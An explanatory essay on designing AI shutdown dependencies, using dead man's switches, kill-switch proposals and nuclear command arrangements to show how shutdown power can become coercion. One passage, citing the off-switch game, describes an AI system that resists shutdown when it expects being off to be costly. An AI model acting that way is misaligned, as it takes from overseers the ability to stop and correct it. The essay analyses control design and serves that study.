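# Designing AI shutdown dependencies that cannot be used for coercion

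## What is a shutdown dependency?

A shutdown dependency is an arrangement in which an AI system keeps running only while it receives valid authorisation from its controllers. If the authorisation stops, the system shuts down without anyone having to press a button. The idea comes from the dead man's switch, which engineers fitted to trams and underground trains in the early twentieth century so that a vehicle would halt if its driver collapsed. For AI, it is still largely a proposal. *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026) reports one version from Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. In this version, each chip in a data centre must receive a message from "the authorities" every minute, or the system does not operate. The attraction is that a machine cannot keep working after it has lost the people who supervise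 it. The worry is that anyone who can interrupt the signal gains power, because they can stop the system and everything that relies on it.

### The dead man's switch

Many lawn mowers have a dead man's switch. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Walk-Behind Power Lawn Mowers* (2012) requires rotary mowers made after June 1982 to have a control that the operator must hold for the blade to keep turning. When the operator lets go, the blade must stop completely within 3.0 seconds, even from full speed. Gripping the control again must not be enough to restart it. The manufacturer must add a second control, or make the first require two distinct actions, so that a stray touch cannot start the blade.

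A simple handle or pedal on a train can fail because a driver who faints may keep leaning on it. Most American locomotives that run faster than 25 miles an hour therefore carry an alerter, a timer that resets when the driver moves the throttle or a brake handle, or sounds the horn or bell. The federal rule, in the text that FindLaw publishes, sets the interval in seconds at 2400 divided by the speed in miles per hour, give or take ten seconds. That is 40 seconds at 60 miles an hour and 80 seconds at 30, so at either speed the train travels about two-thirds of a mile without any activity from the driver before an alarm sounds. Below 20 miles an hour, the interval stays at about two minutes. If the driver does not respond to the alarm, the brakes come on and stop the train, according to the definition in omb.report's *49 CFR 229*, a copy of the locomotive regulations.

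The mower and the locomotive both stop when they lose their operator, but the switch itself doesn't guarantee that result. A spring pushes the switch into one position whenever nobody is holding it in the other. An electrician can wire it so that letting go breaks a circuit and cuts power to a motor, or so that letting go completes a circuit and detonates a bomb. The holder grips the same kind of switch in both cases, and fainting or being shot would release either one.

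A lawnmower's safety bar and a sprung switch wired to a bomb both act when the person holding them lets go, but they affect the people nearby differently. A bystander who sees a child run towards a mower can knock the operator's hand off the bar to stop it. Police facing someone who is holding down the bomb's switch cannot shoot or grab him, because the bomb would go off when he let go. They have to keep him awake and calm, and they have a strong reason to listen to what he wants, so the switch protects him instead of the public.

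### The five parts

A full description of a shutdown dependency has five parts. The controller is the person, office or group whose signal the system depends on. The signal is whatever counts as the controller's consent, from pressure on a bar to an encrypted message. A heartbeat is a signal that repeats at fixed intervals to show that the controller is still there and still consents. The timeout is the length of silence after which the system treats its controller as lost. The default on silence is what the system does after the timeout. The way back is whatever has to happen before normal operation can resume.

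| | Lawn mower | Locomotive alerter | Nitzberg's proposal for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | The operator | The driver | "The authorities", not further identified |
| Signal | Unbroken hold on the control | Movement of throttle, brake, horn or bell, or a manual reset | A message to each chip |
| Timeout | None: braking starts at release | 2400 ÷ speed in mph, in seconds, then an alarm | One minute |
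| Default on silence | Blade stops within 3 seconds | Brakes stop the train | The system does not operate |
| Way back | A second deliberate action | The driver sets the train going again | Not specified |

The gaps in the last column are typical of a proposal sketched in an interview, but they leave out most of the politically important details. Who "the authorities" are determines who can stop the system, and how the system is restored afterward determines how much damage a stop does.

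A long timeout lets a system keep running unsupervised, but a short one causes more false stops, which are shutdowns that happen even though the controllers are present and want the system to run. A mower can stop immediately, with no timeout, because a false stop delays its owner by only a few seconds. Braking a train every time the driver's hands came to rest would be intolerable, so the train waits for an interval and sounds an alarm before braking.

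It is easy to overlook how a machine restarts after a shutdown. For mowers with only a manual starter, the American standard requires the control to stop the blade but leave the engine running. Congress added exceptions in 1981, so a manufacturer may now let the control stop the engine too if the starter is within 24 inches of the top of the handle or if a foot shield surrounds the whole mower. These details matter because a tiresome restart tempts people to tie the bar down, which disables the dead man's switch.

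Whether an AI system can be restarted also depends on what is kept when it is shut down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) distinguishes an off-switch, which suspends a system while its data remain in storage, from a kill switch, which deletes it. The distinction matters for safety as well as for AI rights. The paper cites the off-switch game, a formal model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, in which a system's willingness to be switched off depends on how bad it expects being off to be. If that model is a fair guide, a system that can count on being restarted has less reason to resist shutdown.

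### Kill switches and predelegation

Most policy writers use "kill switch" more broadly than that paper does, for any means of stopping an AI system on command, and the broader sense is more useful. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a mechanism that lets an organisation rapidly shut down a process it believes is contributing to a harmful event. Refineries and chemical plants have long had such systems. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, people responding to an AI incident must first find out where it started, choose the least disruptive measure that will halt it, and contact whoever has technical control of that measure. After the measure is used, they must check that it worked.

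An AI system with a kill switch therefore keeps running if everyone who could shut it down does nothing, whether because they are asleep, dead or undecided, while a system with a shutdown dependency stops if nobody acts.

A procedure that OpenAI described in August 2026 comes close to being a shutdown dependency. When the company's monitoring raises a flag during certain training runs and tests, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. Because a person still has to do the pausing, the procedure is a kill switch with a deadline rather than a shutdown dependency.

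The usual argument for a shutdown dependency is that a command to stop may never arrive. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes chips that work only if they have recently received authorisation, arguing that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded, offline chips in unknown places. Companies may also be reluctant to send the command. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that cutting off a local system is "probably technically trivial" but that companies have poor incentives to do it, because they would lose money and competitive position. With a dependency, the system stops if its controllers do nothing, but this makes little difference if a company renews its authorisations out of habit or with a script.

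The controllers of a shutdown dependency can also stop the system on purpose by withholding the signal, as the owner of a mower does at the end of a row. This gives them the powers of a kill switch, so the unsettled disputes over who should hold one apply to them too. A bipartisan bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. It was still in committee in September 2026. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

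Predelegation is a third way to prepare for silence. A superior gives subordinates authority in advance, to use if they cannot reach the superior. For example, a restaurant owner might tell the head waiter to decide about refunds whenever the owner's phone is off. The restaurant then stays open while the owner is unreachable, whereas under a shutdown dependency it would close. If an AI system's controllers fell silent and it carried on under a deputy's orders or its own judgement, that would also be predelegation.

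### Safe for whom?

Engineers call a system fail-safe if loss of control leads to a harmless state, as in a gas cooker whose valve shuts when the flame goes out. In a fail-deadly system, loss of control leads to a harmful act, usually retaliation. For example, a disgruntled programmer might set his company's files to erase themselves if his name disappears from the payroll. Nuclear forces have used both principles. Bombers turned back unless they received an order to proceed, and the Soviet Perimeter system could arrange a launch after the leadership was dead.

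*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) gives two meanings of "fail-safe" and calls them opposing design alternatives. In the first, a failing system protects specified property, data or lives, even if its security suffers. In the second, which Shirey would rather call "fail-secure", the system stays secure even if something or someone is harmed. For example, an electric door lock that opens during a power cut lets people escape a fire, while one that stays locked protects the valuables behind it. Shirey advises authors not to use "fail-safe" without defining it.

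The same conflict arises when an AI system stops. Suppose that a storm cuts the cable carrying the controllers' signal to two systems, and both shut down when the timeout passes. One drafts letters, and its users are inconvenienced but can write their own. The other orders and routes a hospital's blood, oxygen and medicines, so its shutdown endangers patients once supplies run low. The design is fail-safe with respect to what the second system might do if it escaped supervision, but not with respect to the patients who depend on it.

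According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), off-switches are difficult partly because something else has to take over critical tasks, such as driving, after a shutdown. For the hospital, a tolerable default on silence would include a handover, perhaps to a simple program that repeats last week's order, or to clerks with a telephone and a list. The problem grows with the number of organisations that rely on one system. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and that organisations need to plan for it.

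### Threats, commitments and hostages

If stopping a system can hurt people, someone can threaten to stop it. The standard vocabulary for threats comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's book *Arms and Influence* (1966). Its chapter "The Art of Commitment" discusses threats that commit a country to an action it might prefer not to take when the moment comes. A commitment device is anything that binds its owner in this way. A smoker makes one when he gives a friend £500 and tells her to donate it to a political party he detests if he lights another cigarette. Schelling's example is an army that burns the bridge behind it so that an advancing enemy can no longer count on it to retreat. For much the same reason, some strategists have wanted a nuclear response that nobody can call off.

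Coercion means using a threat of harm to change what another party does. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* argues that it requires the victim to anticipate the harm and be able to avoid it by giving in. A mugger who makes someone hand over a wallet is using coercion, but a pickpocket who takes it is not. Every threat therefore needs an assurance that compliance will prevent the harm, because a victim who expects to suffer either way has no reason to comply.

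Coercion can aim to prevent an act, which is called deterrence, or to bring one about, which is called compellence. A guard dog behind a gate deters intruders, while a landlord who turns off the heating until the tenant moves out is using compellence. Schelling explains the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across the road deters others from passing, because they would have to choose to collide with the parked car. To compel the parked driver to move, another driver has to approach so fast that only the parked driver can still prevent a crash. Compellence also needs a deadline, unlike deterrence.

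One side can also compel another without force by withholding something it depends on. In June 1945, French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French had no other source, and they withdrew.

A hostage is a person, group or asset that will come to harm if someone refuses a demand or breaks a promise. Schelling calls hostages "the power to hurt in its purest form". An asset such as a passport is a hostage when a hotel keeps it until the guest pays the bill.

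The controllers of the hospital's supply system could do what Truman did. To carry out a threat, they would only have to let the signal lapse. The timeout would set the deadline, and the patients would be the hostages. A criminal or foreign government that captured the controllers or cut the cable could make the same demand. The operator of a lawn mower can stop the machine just as easily but gains no power over anyone, because nobody is hurt when the blade stops. Any design for such a system has to establish when dependence on humans protects people and when it gives someone a threat.

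## What have nuclear forces been set to do when their commanders fall silent?

Nuclear-armed states let very few people order the use of nuclear weapons, so those people and their communications are an obvious target. A decapitation strike aims to kill them or cut them off before they can order retaliation. Planners therefore have to decide in peacetime what bomber crews, submarine captains and missile crews will do if no order arrives. Silence is hard to interpret because it could mean that the capital has been destroyed, that a transmitter has failed, or that the president is alive and has no orders to give.

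American, British and Soviet planners came up with four main answers. The table shows what each force listens for, how long it waits, what happens next and what people still have to decide.

| | Signal | Timeout | Default on silence | Remaining human decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American bombers under "Fail Safe", 1958 | A "go" word by radio | Arrival at a set point on the route | Fly home | Someone must order the attack |
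| American predelegation, from 1956 | A decision by the president or a stand-in | No fixed period in the declassified text | Authority passes to a senior commander | The commander judges whether the attack is real and how to respond |
| British letters of last resort | Naval messages and, reportedly, BBC radio | In 1983, four hours for a first step; reportedly days for a later check | The captain opens the prime minister's letter | The captain judges whether the state has gone, and perhaps what to do |
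| Soviet Perimeter system | Working links to the General Staff | By one account, none once sensors have registered a nuclear attack | Launch, if the sensors have registered an attack | Leaders switch it on beforehand; witnesses disagree about the rest |

### Bombers that turned back

Bombers are easy to destroy on the ground, and by 1958 the head of the US Air Force was worried about losing his bombers this way. In a top-secret note to the other service chiefs, now public as the State Department's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, he explained that radar gave little warning, leaders took too long to decide, and nobody had authority to launch the bombers ready for take-off. Launching them at the first alarm would save them from an attack, but the alarm might be false.

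The Air Force's solution was a procedure called "Fail Safe". Before take-off, commanders gave each crew a point on the route to its target. A crew that reached that point without hearing the "go" word flew home, so the timeout depended on the aircraft's position rather than on elapsed time. In several months of tests, the word reached 95% of the aircraft, and the Air Force expected better radios to bring the figure close to 100%. On 1 March 1958, the Air Force's chief told Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, to use this procedure and launch the alert force automatically in a defence emergency.

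*The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) describes the procedure as part of a wider drive for speed, in which the command put more and more of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert. Crews practised constantly and, according to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, always set out for the turning point without knowing whether they were on a test or going to war.

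Later in 1958, Strategic Air Command also tried keeping armed B-52 bombers in the air around the clock. Burr (2010), an analyst at the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that headquarters sent the crews frequent messages that needed no answer, and that a different message would have committed them to combat. The routine messages served partly as a heartbeat signal, because a crew that stopped hearing them had reason to doubt its radio.

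Suppose 100 bombers take off with orders to turn back unless they receive a "go" message, which has a 95% chance of reaching each one. In a real war, about 5 crews miss the message and fly home while the rest attack. After a false alarm, nobody sends the message, so all 100 turn back, including any with broken radios.

Now suppose the crews have orders to attack unless they hear a recall. In a real war all 100 attack. After a false alarm, headquarters sends the recall, but about 5 crews miss it and go on to bomb the Soviet Union. The chance that all 100 hear it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the chance that at least one bomber attacks by mistake is about 99%. Even if better radios gave each message a 99.9% chance of arriving, at least one bomber would still attack after about one false alarm in ten, and the chance of a mistaken attack over ten false alarms would be 63%.

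These figures assume that each radio fails independently. If failures usually came from a single broken transmitter that silenced the whole force, the recall would fail in only 5% of false alarms, but all 100 bombers would then attack.

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958) made the same comparison without the sums in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. With hundreds of aircraft and repeated false alarms, he wrote, an attack-unless-recalled rule would make accidental war almost certain. Keeping the bombers on the ground until the evidence was clear would have left them exposed and made a Soviet attack more tempting. Having them turn back unless ordered to attack let the Air Force launch them early and delay the final decision.

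The procedure could not cover missiles, which nobody can call back after launch, and the Air Force chief's note accepts that no one would want to fire them on an alarm that might be false. It also depended on the crews' obedience. Burr quotes the memoir of Don Clawson, an Air Force pilot, who wrote that no electronic lock on the B-52 stopped a crew from arming and dropping its bombs. Looking back, Clawson was amazed at how completely the system had relied on the crews' integrity.

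### Authority given in advance

Bombers that turn back unless they receive a "go" word also need somebody alive to send it. If an attack killed the president and everyone entitled to act for him, the bombers would go home. Dwight Eisenhower, president from 1953 to 1961, guarded against this with predelegation, which meant authorizing commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reports that in late 1956 he let air defence units use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States, in May 1957 he approved broader guidelines, and in late 1959 he approved instructions for the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic.

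*Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, which the State Department has published in part, allowed the head of Strategic Air Command to "expend" nuclear weapons when events clearly left no time for a decision by the president or a stand-in. The rule for retaliating after a nuclear attack on the United States was stricter. The president had to order the retaliation unless he and the Defense Department could no longer communicate, and a procedure he had approved had to confirm that the attack had happened. The commander's authority lasted only until somebody could reach the president again.

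The declassified passages set no timeout, so a commander had to judge for himself that time had run out. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told that commander to warn the crews of his retaliatory aircraft that they might be recalled before they reached the target area. Such a recall works only if the crews hear it, so it reintroduced the risk that the "Fail Safe" procedure had avoided.

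*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) lists the attacks that commanders could answer with nuclear weapons under authority given in advance. They included a submarine firing missiles at the United States and a major assault on an area abroad occupied by large American forces. The attack didn't have to be nuclear. If Soviet-bloc armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the European commander could have replied with nuclear weapons.

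Eisenhower edited the wording of the instructions several times because he feared that a commander might assume the authority through "accident or misinformation". He thought giving it to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven senior officers to read the instructions.

His successors' advisers were uneasy about the arrangement. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, a White House aide, warned John F. Kennedy that a subordinate who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin and Cuban missile crises. In 1963 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, worried that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He concluded that only the president should decide, but in March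 1964 he recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version of the instructions, and Johnson did.

It was unclear who would control nuclear forces if the president was killed. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes a military aide's notes from March 1964, when the United States had no vice president. The Speaker of the House was next in line by law, but in the notes, the power passes to Defense Secretary McNamara.

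Until October 1968, US instructions code-named Furtherance required commanders to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. This applied even if only one of the two had attacked, or if the attack was conventional or accidental. The purpose was to prevent a breakdown in the chain of command, according to notes of a White House meeting on 14 October 1968 that the National Security Archive has published.

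At that meeting Johnson's advisers proposed three changes that would let commanders strike one country without striking the other, answer a small or accidental attack with a limited response, and meet a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of the old rule, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the changes the next day.

The old response was a rigid order that people rather than machines would have carried out, though Burr calls it nearly automatic. Since a revision of the war plan in the early 1960s, the president had been able to spare individual countries. The officers who would act in his absence, probably with poorer information and fewer people to consult, apparently could not. It is not publicly known whether the United States still has any form of predelegation.

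### A letter in the safe

In Britain, only the prime minister can order a nuclear strike (The Japan Times, 2025). John Gower, a retired rear admiral who oversaw nuclear command policy at the Ministry of Defence, writes in *United Kingdom* (2019) that in a crisis the prime minister can name deputies to take over the decision if he or she dies. But Britain is small, and a heavy enough attack could also kill the deputies and destroy the means of sending an order.

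Each new prime minister therefore writes a letter to the captains of the four submarines that carry Britain's nuclear missiles, at least one of which is always at sea. The letter contains the prime minister's last instruction if such an attack has happened. It stays sealed aboard the submarine, and when the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy it unread. According to the encyclopaedia article *Letters of last resort*, there are said to be four basic options:

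- retaliate
- do not retaliate
- put the submarine under the command of an ally, such as the United States or Australia
- use your own judgement

The evidence for this list comes from press and broadcast reports rather than official papers. In *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*, the journalist Tom Pashby reports asking the Ministry of Defence for its records of the options. The ministry replied that it held none and pointed out that the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, administers the letters.

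A submarine captain who hears nothing from home cannot call to ask why, because transmitting could give away the submarine's position. Gower writes that the navy could not tolerate any system that required a reply. The captain must therefore use what the submarine does and doesn't receive to work out whether the country still exists.

Gower says only that the captain must complete a long, multi-stage process before opening the prime minister's letter. *Letters of last resort* describes an older rule, citing a Cabinet Office brief of May 1983. Submarines with Polaris missiles, which Britain used before its current Trident missiles, also carried a letter from the fleet commander. The captain was to open that letter first, after an evident nuclear attack on Britain or four hours without British naval communications. It set out the conditions for opening the prime minister's letter, so four hours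 of silence was not enough by itself to justify opening the prime minister's letter.

The best-known check is to tune in to *Today*, the morning news programme on BBC Radio 4. The historian Peter Hennessy, quoted in The Independent, wrote that this would be the captain's final test. If the presenters were missing for a secret number of days, the captain would open the orders. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, quotes a more cautious version, in which listening for *Today* is one of the last tests.

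A national broadcast is a sensible heartbeat signal because the BBC sends it out every weekday anyway and an enemy would find it hard to fake for long. But it can fail, and Forces News mentions reports that submarines briefly went on nuclear alert in 2004 when Radio 4 went off air for fifteen minutes. If the reports are true, the submarines must have been far from opening the letter, since the final test takes days.

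British missiles have no permissive action links, which are locks that open only with a code from a higher authority. Gower explains that the last-resort policy rules them out, because a captain whose government had been destroyed could not get the code. Each submarine carries everything it needs to fire, which preserves the ability to retaliate but leaves procedures and the crew as the main safeguards against an unauthorized launch.

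Only the prime minister knows what the letter says, and therefore whether the British system is fail-safe or fail-deadly. An enemy cannot rule out retaliation, whatever the letter says.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

Soviet designers began work on Perimeter in the 1970s, and it entered service in 1985 or 1986. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, describes it as a backup to Kazbek, the network that normally carries launch orders. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a Kazbek briefcase, and missile command posts need codes from at least two of the three. Perimeter is meant for a war in which nobody is left to use the briefcases. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand, a name that former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev used in a veiled threat in 2025.

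The most detailed early account comes from Bruce Blair of the Brookings Institution. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system and with American officials who confirmed key details. In his account it works in five steps:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends an activation message to a radio station in a bunker south of Moscow. The message includes part of the unlock codes, which the General Staff keeps to itself so that lower ranks cannot launch missiles without permission.
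2. Instruments monitor the links to the General Staff and detect nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If the links break and the instruments detect explosions, the equipment assembles a launch order with the full codes. It transmits the order through a buried antenna to sites up to 600 miles away.
4. Special rockets at those sites record the order and launch themselves.
5. For about half an hour the rockets fly over the country's missile fields and broadcast the order. The nuclear missiles below can then fire without any action by their own crews.

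The Soviet military rehearsed the sequence on 13 November 1984. The General Staff sent the activation message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to the station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a long-range missile there, which left its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart.

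The exercise is good evidence that the relay worked, but much weaker evidence of what would set it off in a war, since there had been no nuclear explosion and the General Staff had started the sequence itself.

Blair wrote that a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest of the system was automatic. Others in a position to know gave conflicting accounts. Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in 1992 that light, radioactivity and blast pressure would trigger the system to launch all the missiles automatically, even if every command centre had been destroyed. In 1993 Vitaly Katayev, who had advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on weapons, said that Perimeter had been "definitely operational" by the early 1980s. He also said that sensors triggered it, but that it was not completely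 automatic because somebody had to switch it on in a crisis.

Colonel General Andrian Danilevich, an assistant to the chief of the General Staff in the 1980s, said that the military had considered such a system but rejected it because an automatic trigger seemed too dangerous and better early warning had made it unnecessary. Viktor Surikov, a deputy director of a missile research institute, said that engineers had designed an automatic version but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev turned it down on Korobushin's advice. Korobushin, however, described the system as existing.

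More recent accounts put a human decision near the end of the process. Pavel Podvig, a researcher who specialises in Russian nuclear forces, says the system needs human action before it can launch. The journalist David Hoffman describes three duty officers in a deep, globe-shaped bunker. According to Beudot's summary of Hoffman's account in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, the officers decide whether to fire the command rockets only after they have received advance permission, lost contact with the leadership and seen sensor readings that indicate a nuclear attack. Hoffman says the Soviet designers also considered a fully automatic machine but thought it crazy.

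Valery Yarynich, who helped to develop Perimeter, gave a similar description to *Wired* magazine. Once switched on, the system looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and, if it found any, checked its links to the General Staff. If the links held and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, it shut down. If the links were dead, authority passed at once to whoever was on duty in the bunker. In this account, the system shut down when its timer ran out, whereas an ordinary dead man's switch triggers at that point.

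Some of the disagreement may come from the word "automatic". Danilevich and Surikov could have been talking about a machine that needed no human operator, while Korobushin and Katayev described sensors and a relay that the Soviet Union did build. Blair's small team and Hoffman's duty officers may be the same people. If they are, the dispute is about whether those officers had the right to refuse. By 2007 Blair was calling the system "semi-automatic".

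Russia's Perimeter system now seems more likely to leave the launch decision to a human in the bunker than to launch fully automatically, but the evidence comes mostly from interviews. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed that Perimeter was still on duty. Ryabikhin found almost no other official information about it, and he treats a report that its core runs on artificial intelligence software as unconfirmed.

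Whether the officers would fire is uncertain. Hoffman thought a well-drilled crew would press the button once the conditions on its short checklist were met, but Yarynich hoped they would see no point in firing "if half the globe is already wiped out".

Blair saw American predelegation as a version of the same idea, with less machinery and more people holding authority. He also wrote that the military in both countries already held every code needed to order an all-out attack, contrary to the common belief that it would need codes from the president before it could launch.

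### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise. Specialists call this requirement "always/never", and Gower treats both halves as essential to a credible deterrent. The two halves conflict when an order might not get through, because anything that lets a weapon fire without a fresh order can also let it fire by mistake. Wohlstetter remarked that warning, decision and communication would all be much easier if planners did not have to guard against both deliberate attack and accident. Choosing the timeout for a shutdown dependency involves a similar trade-off.

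The "Fail Safe" procedure accepts failures of "always", meaning that forces may not attack when ordered. A lost message would keep part of the US force from attacking, and an enemy who destroyed or jammed every transmitter could send the whole force home. In return, a broken radio cannot start a war, though a mistaken "go" message or a disobedient crew still could.

Predelegation helps ensure that nuclear weapons can "always" be used in retaliation if the president is killed, but it relies on a commander's judgement to ensure they are "never" used by mistake. McNamara feared that an officer who had just learned of a nuclear explosion and could not reach Washington might mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. The changes of 1968 did not make that mistake less likely, but they reduced the harm it could do. A limited strike in response to an accidental attack would still do terrible harm,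 but less than launching everything at two countries.

The British arrangement reduces the risk of a mistaken launch by giving the captain time to check whether the state has survived. A hidden submarine can take days over these checks, whereas a bomber runs short of fuel and a missile silo may not survive the next hour. A captain could still wrongly conclude that the state had gone, especially if a fault in the submarine's own receivers cut off both the navy's signals and the BBC's. If the prime minister's letter forbids retaliation, the missiles will stay in their tubes after Britain's destruction, but by the prime minister's choice rather than a failure of the system.

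With Perimeter, the likely error depends on whether anyone has switched it on. If it is off, as most accounts say it normally is, it would not respond to a surprise attack that killed the leadership, and "always" would fail. When it is on, the main protection for "never" is that a launch requires both a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact. If the sensors gave a false reading on one day in 10,000 and the links failed on one day in 100, two unrelated faults would coincide on about one day in a million. But a single accidental nuclear explosion near the General Staff's headquarters could set off the sensors and cut the links at once. The launch would then go ahead unless the officers in the bunker were able and willing to stop it.

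## Why might a state want a response that nobody can call off?

A state might set up an automatic response because its leaders expect to be killed before they can retaliate. It might also want one because its enemies doubt that surviving leaders would retaliate. Suppose a surprise attack destroys half of a country's cities. The surviving president can fire the remaining missiles, but that would kill millions of people without bringing anyone back, and the enemy might then destroy the other half. An enemy who expects the president to hold back has little to fear from attacking, but would have much more to fear if the missiles would fire whatever the president wanted.

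In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) explains why giving up a choice in this way can be an advantage. He uses "threat" only for a statement that one will respond to the other side's misbehavior by doing something one would rather not do when the time came. A householder who says she will call the police on a trespasser is only giving a warning, since she would want to call them anyway. A dinner guest who says he will blow up the room unless somebody closes the window is making a threat, and nobody will believe him unless he has left himself no choice.

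### A game with two moves

In a simple version of the problem, an attacker decides whether to attack, and the defender then decides whether to punish the attack. The attacker gains G by attacking and loses D if the defender punishes it. The defender loses L if it is attacked. If it then punishes the attacker, it recovers none of L and loses a small further amount, c.

| | Attacker's result | Defender's result |
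|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no punishment | G | −L |
| Attack, then punishment | G − D | −L − c |

The game can be solved by working backward from the defender's choice. After an attack, the defender gets −L if it does nothing and −L − c if it punishes, so it does not punish. The attacker can work this out in advance, so it attacks, expecting to gain G. The size of D makes no difference, because the attacker does not expect to suffer it.

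Suppose that, before the game starts, the defender connects its weapons to a device that punishes an attack with probability q and that nobody can switch off. The attacker expects G − qD from attacking, so it holds back if qD is greater than G. If G is 10 and D is 100, the device only has to work slightly more than 10% of the time. Schelling derives the same condition in other symbols. He also objects to the usual idea that a trip wire either works or doesn't, because he thinks it reduces "a more complicated range of probabilities" to two extremes.

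The attacker's estimate of q matters, not the result of an engineer's tests. An enemy who thinks that one British prime minister in five leaves orders to retaliate, and that the submarine captains would obey, would put q at about 20%.

If the device deters the attack, the defender ends up with 0 instead of −L. It gains by giving up the freedom to choose its best response after an attack. A bank gains in the same way from a time lock on its vault. Robbers have no reason to threaten a manager who cannot open the vault before morning, provided they know about the lock. Schelling mentions lorries with signs stating that the driver does not control the alarm.

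### Making the threat work

To deter an enemy, a threat has to be one the enemy knows about and believes. It must also be hard for the state making it to cancel, and the enemy must be able to avoid the punishment by complying.

A threat that does not reach its target is useless. Schelling gives the example of a parent who tells a crying child to stop or be given something to cry about, but the child is crying too loudly to hear. He adds that children sometimes seem to know that a threat they can't hear won't work.

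Getting the enemy to believe a threat is harder than announcing it. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold its position in Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically." His colleagues repeated the last word in chorus. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling doubts that a government should rely on performances like this. But he notes that John F. Kennedy did something similar in October 1962, when he promised a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union if any nuclear missile was launched from Cuba against a country in the western hemisphere. Although Kennedy's own defence policy was to keep a response in proportion to the provocation, Schelling found the statement partly believable, because making it in public during a crisis must have made such a response somewhat more likely.

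Troops can make a commitment more convincing than speeches can. The United States kept about 7,000 soldiers in West Berlin, far too few to stop the Soviet army. Schelling argues that they were effective because their deaths would have made it almost impossible for Washington to stay out of a war.

Some governments have tried to use law to make resistance hard to cancel. In 1949 Norway directed its officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government told them to, and to assume that any order to stop was false. Switzerland had given its soldiers a similar order in April 1940. Schelling thinks the main aims were discipline and morale, but an invader who knew about the orders could not expect to end the fighting by capturing the cabinet. However, a Norwegian officer would also have had to ignore a genuine order to stop, even if the government had negotiated a good truce.

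Finally, complying has to be better for the enemy than not complying. Schelling says he tried to control one of his children with vague threats of his anger, and another child pointed out that "Daddy's mad already." In the two-move game, let e be the chance, in the attacker's view, that the device will punish the attacker even without an attack. Holding back is now worth −eD instead of 0, so the device deters only if (q − e)D is greater than G. With the earlier numbers, a device that responds to 90% of attacks but has an 85% chance of going off without one does not deter, because attacking adds only 5 to the expected punishment and brings a gain of 10.

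Real devices should be much better than that. But a government convinced that its enemy is about to strike will reason similarly, and a more fearsome enemy device may only make it act sooner.

### The cost of a mistake

A perfect device does its owner no harm when the threat succeeds, because it never fires. But real sensors and computers make mistakes, and if nobody can call off the response, a mistake can start a war.

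Suppose that the chance of an attack is 2% a year without the device and 0.5% with it, and that the device has a 1% chance each year of going off by accident. If each attack causes a loss of L, the device prevents an average loss of 0.015L a year. An accident causes a loss of 2L, because it devastates another country and provokes retaliation, so accidents add an average loss of 0.02L a year. This is more than the device prevents, so the state is better off without it, even though it stops three out of four attacks.

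These numbers are invented, and the answer would reverse if the accident rate were below the break-even point of 0.75% a year. Nobody could measure the rate that precisely by watching the device run. A device with a 1% rate has a 74% chance of running for thirty years without an accident, and one with a 0.5% rate has an 86% chance, so thirty years without an accident would do little to show which rate the state's device has.

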